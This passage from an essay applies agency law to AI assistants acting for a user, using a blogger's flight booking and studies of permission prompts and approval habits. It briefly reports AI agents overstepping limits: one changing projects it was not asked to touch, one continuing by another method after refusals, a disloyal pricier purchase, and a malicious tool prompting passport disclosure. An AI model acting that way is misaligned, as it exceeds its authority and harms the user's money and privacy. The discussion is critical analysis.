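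AI assistants fit this law imperfectly. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a human agent who spends $150 on postage against a $100 limit has to pay the extra $50 himself. Software can't pay, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that it can't owe anyone loyalty either, so the duty has to fall on someone else, such as the company that deploys it. The user may well have to pay. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national laws from the United Nations' trade law commission, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. UNCITRAL adds that a surprising outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this attribution. An Ohio statute, available on Trellis, lets two electronic agents form a contract that no human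 knew about. The blogger may therefore have to pay for a flight without having agreed to it.

The test for implied authority is still useful, provided we ask what a sensible human assistant with the same information would have concluded.

### Booking the flight

Airlines need passport details for international flights, so giving the airline the blogger's passport number is part of booking one, but not part of booking her a domestic flight to Chicago. Wu and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious booking tool may prompt an agent to include a passport number for a domestic flight that doesn't require one. The blogger let the assistant give her number to an airline last spring, which supports giving it to an airline again but not sending it to a site that compares hotel prices, because she had only agreed to share it with an airline.

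Whether the assistant may give up a refund is a harder question. It has to accept some fare, and cheap ones often come without refunds. If it has booked six nonrefundable fares for her and she has never minded, it can reasonably book a seventh at a similar price. Even fares she bought herself count here, because she has left the choice of fare to the assistant and her habits help to show how she wants it made. This doesn't apply to the newspaper's requests, which she never left to the assistant.

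Her habits can also be out of date. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. If the festival's organisers have just emailed that the dates may change, the assistant should ask her before it buys a ticket she can't return, however many she has bought before. If they have cancelled the festival, the assistant's authority to buy a ticket has probably ended, because it should infer that she no longer wants to go.

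An AI agent can't presume consent to a disloyal booking from a person's past choices. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450, because the agent's company has a deal with the more expensive seller. The blogger may have accepted ten fares that the assistant picked this way, but she didn't know about the cheaper ones. DeMott notes that a principal's consent to disloyalty is effective only if it concerns a specific act or type of act and the agent has disclosed the material facts.

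Answering the friend's email is outside the task, because booking a flight doesn't require it. If the assistant has often sent people the blogger's arrival times, with her knowledge, it can send them to the friend too. But suppose the friend has offered her the spare room. Accepting would be a promise to stay, and she might prefer a hotel this time. If she has always accepted such invitations herself, the assistant can use her old replies to draft a warm acceptance and leave it for her to send. If it sends the reply without asking and the friend turns another guest away, the blogger may owe the friend an apology, because she let the assistant use her account. She could also ratify the reply by saying that she'd love to stay.

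### Predicting what she would share

An assistant that makes many such decisions could learn from a user's earlier answers. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people, recruited online, to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service or a bank. They could choose to always share, never share, or share or refuse just this once and be asked again next time. A language model then predicted a person's answers from their other answers, facts about them, and the choices of similar people.

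The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, but always guessing yes would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. Answers from just one to four earlier queries raised it to 77.7%. The model's most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of requests. It refused seven out of every eight requests for payment details that people would have granted, and every flight booking needs those details.

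A more basic problem is that the test counted only "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for about a third of requests and "never" for about a tenth, so for more than half they told the assistant to ask again. Someone who says "yes, but ask me next time" has given permission only for this time. Even if a better model could predict with near certainty that she would say yes again, the assistant would still have to ask her.

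Past answers can also be mistakes. Some of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and when participants wrongly believed this data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers will learn to share unnecessary data too.

### Rules and repeated approvals

People could write their own rules for an assistant instead of leaving it to guess. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what its user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The remaining participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of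 four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who wrote rules for the assistant blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for those who judged every action and 53.9% for those who had the model's help. The difference between 40% and 53.9% was not statistically reliable after correction. The rules rarely settled whether an action could go ahead, since 114 of the 140 were "ask". When the assistant did ask, people mostly agreed. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Among those asked, 61% let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass and 74% let it read private messages, compared with 32% and 35% in the group that judged every action. Part of this gap may be due to selection, because people who had written "never"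 didn't see these requests.

A woman who reads the request and decides that she'd like the lounge pass has consented to it, although Yan calls all such actions overreach. More worryingly, when the assistant asked to do something that people had said before the simulation it should never do, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have approved the requests without reading them carefully. No real money or messages were at stake, so we can't learn much from the study about how careful they would otherwise have been.

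People who use AI agents at work often approve the agents' requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read an agent's requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Volunteers were describing their own habits, so they may be less careful than they reported. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests.

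They conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" shouldn't by itself count as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision for her in future. Agency law supports this conclusion. The church knew that Bill was hiring Sam when it accepted him, but a programmer who has approved 300 requests without reading them doesn't know what she has accepted, so her record gives the agent much less authority than it seems to.

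The interviews also show that access isn't the same as authority. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by a different method. That may be fine if the new method avoids what the person objected to. But a refusal, like a permission, can imply more than it states. Someone who won't let an agent open her password file probably doesn't want it to get the password some other way.

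### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant faces 1,000 requests for the blogger's data, in the same proportions as in Wu and colleagues' test. If she thought about each one, she would allow 693 and refuse 307. If a model with the error rates from that test decided every request, it would share about 47 items against her wishes and withhold about 103 that she would have shared. If it decided only when confident, it would make about 15 mistakes, but she would have to decide 741 requests herself.

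Asking her about everything avoids these mistakes only if she stays attentive. If she got tired and approved a fifth of what she would otherwise have refused, she would share 61 items she'd rather have kept private, which is more than the model would share by mistake. So an assistant that asks less could protect her better. But a hasty yes is still her own answer, at least if she had a fair chance to read the question. When the model predicts her choice wrongly, she hasn't consented, unless she knowingly let it decide for her, as the users of Norval and Henderson's imagined databank did.

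It also matters whether she can undo the mistake. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the assistant can book first and show her the result, and she can cancel a wrong choice in a minute or two. If the fare is $500 with no refund and there is a 5% chance that she wouldn't want it, booking without asking costs her $25 on average, while answering a question takes her ten seconds. She can't take back her passport number from a site that has stored it, or a message that her friend has read. Practitioners seem to reason similarly, since 98.1% of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to let an agent read things than to grant it other permissions. That makes sense for computer code, which an agent can read without changing, but it is a poor rule for private letters, because nobody can undo the disclosure once a company's system has read them.

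For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Her silence would be tacit consent only if she saw the countdown and had time to respond, and she may be away from her screen. If she misses it, she can still ratify the action later, but only if she knows what happened. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of thirty experts, that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the important events came earlier. If the agent tells the blogger only "Your flight is booked", she doesn't learn that a comparison site now has her passport number, so being pleased with the flight doesn't mean she approves of sharing the number.

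Sometimes an AI assistant can't reach its user, for example because she is on a flight when the airline cancels her connection and one seat remains on the next plane. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, which lets one person act for another without her consent in narrow circumstances. Booking the seat would be reasonable on that basis, though the assistant could also have asked her before she left what to do if something went wrong.

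The blogger's history may be most useful for choosing which questions to ask her. Yan proposes that an assistant look for a pattern in someone's approvals and suggest a narrow rule for her to confirm. It might tell the blogger that she has accepted six nonrefundable fares under $200 and ask whether it may keep booking such fares without checking. If she says yes, she has expressly consented to the next such booking, and she has had to answer only one question instead of dozens.

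### People who never chose the agent

Suppose the blogger decides to take her sister to Lisbon, and the assistant finds the sister's passport number in an old email. The blogger is relaxed about sharing her own number, but that is no reason to think her sister is. If the sister has let the blogger book their trips for years and knows that this involves her passport, the sister's conduct may well give the blogger implied authority to use the number again.

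The assistant needs other people's permission for anything the blogger would have needed their permission to do herself. It doesn't need consent from everyone it deals with or mentions. For example, she could give a taxi driver her friend's address without asking the friend, so she can have the assistant do it.

An AI assistant may use other people's information in ways its user never would have. Suppose a blogger wants the dates of a festival. She would have opened one or two emails, but her assistant may search all her correspondence, including a friend's account of her own divorce, and send the text to a company's servers. The friend was writing to the blogger, and if she doesn't know about the assistant, she has had no chance to object to it. The blogger's years of letting it read everything show only what the blogger will accept.

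Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected third parties because its standard picture of an agent includes only the agent and its user. In agency law, the people an agent deals with have an interest in knowing whom the agent represents, so they can decide whether to do business with that person. The friend in Lisbon does know whose name is on the reply, but not that software wrote it, and she may answer with something she would tell only the blogger. A line saying that the assistant sent the message would let her decide whether to share it. Even if the blogger has approved a hundred replies without such a line, she can't agree on her friend's behalf to mislead her.
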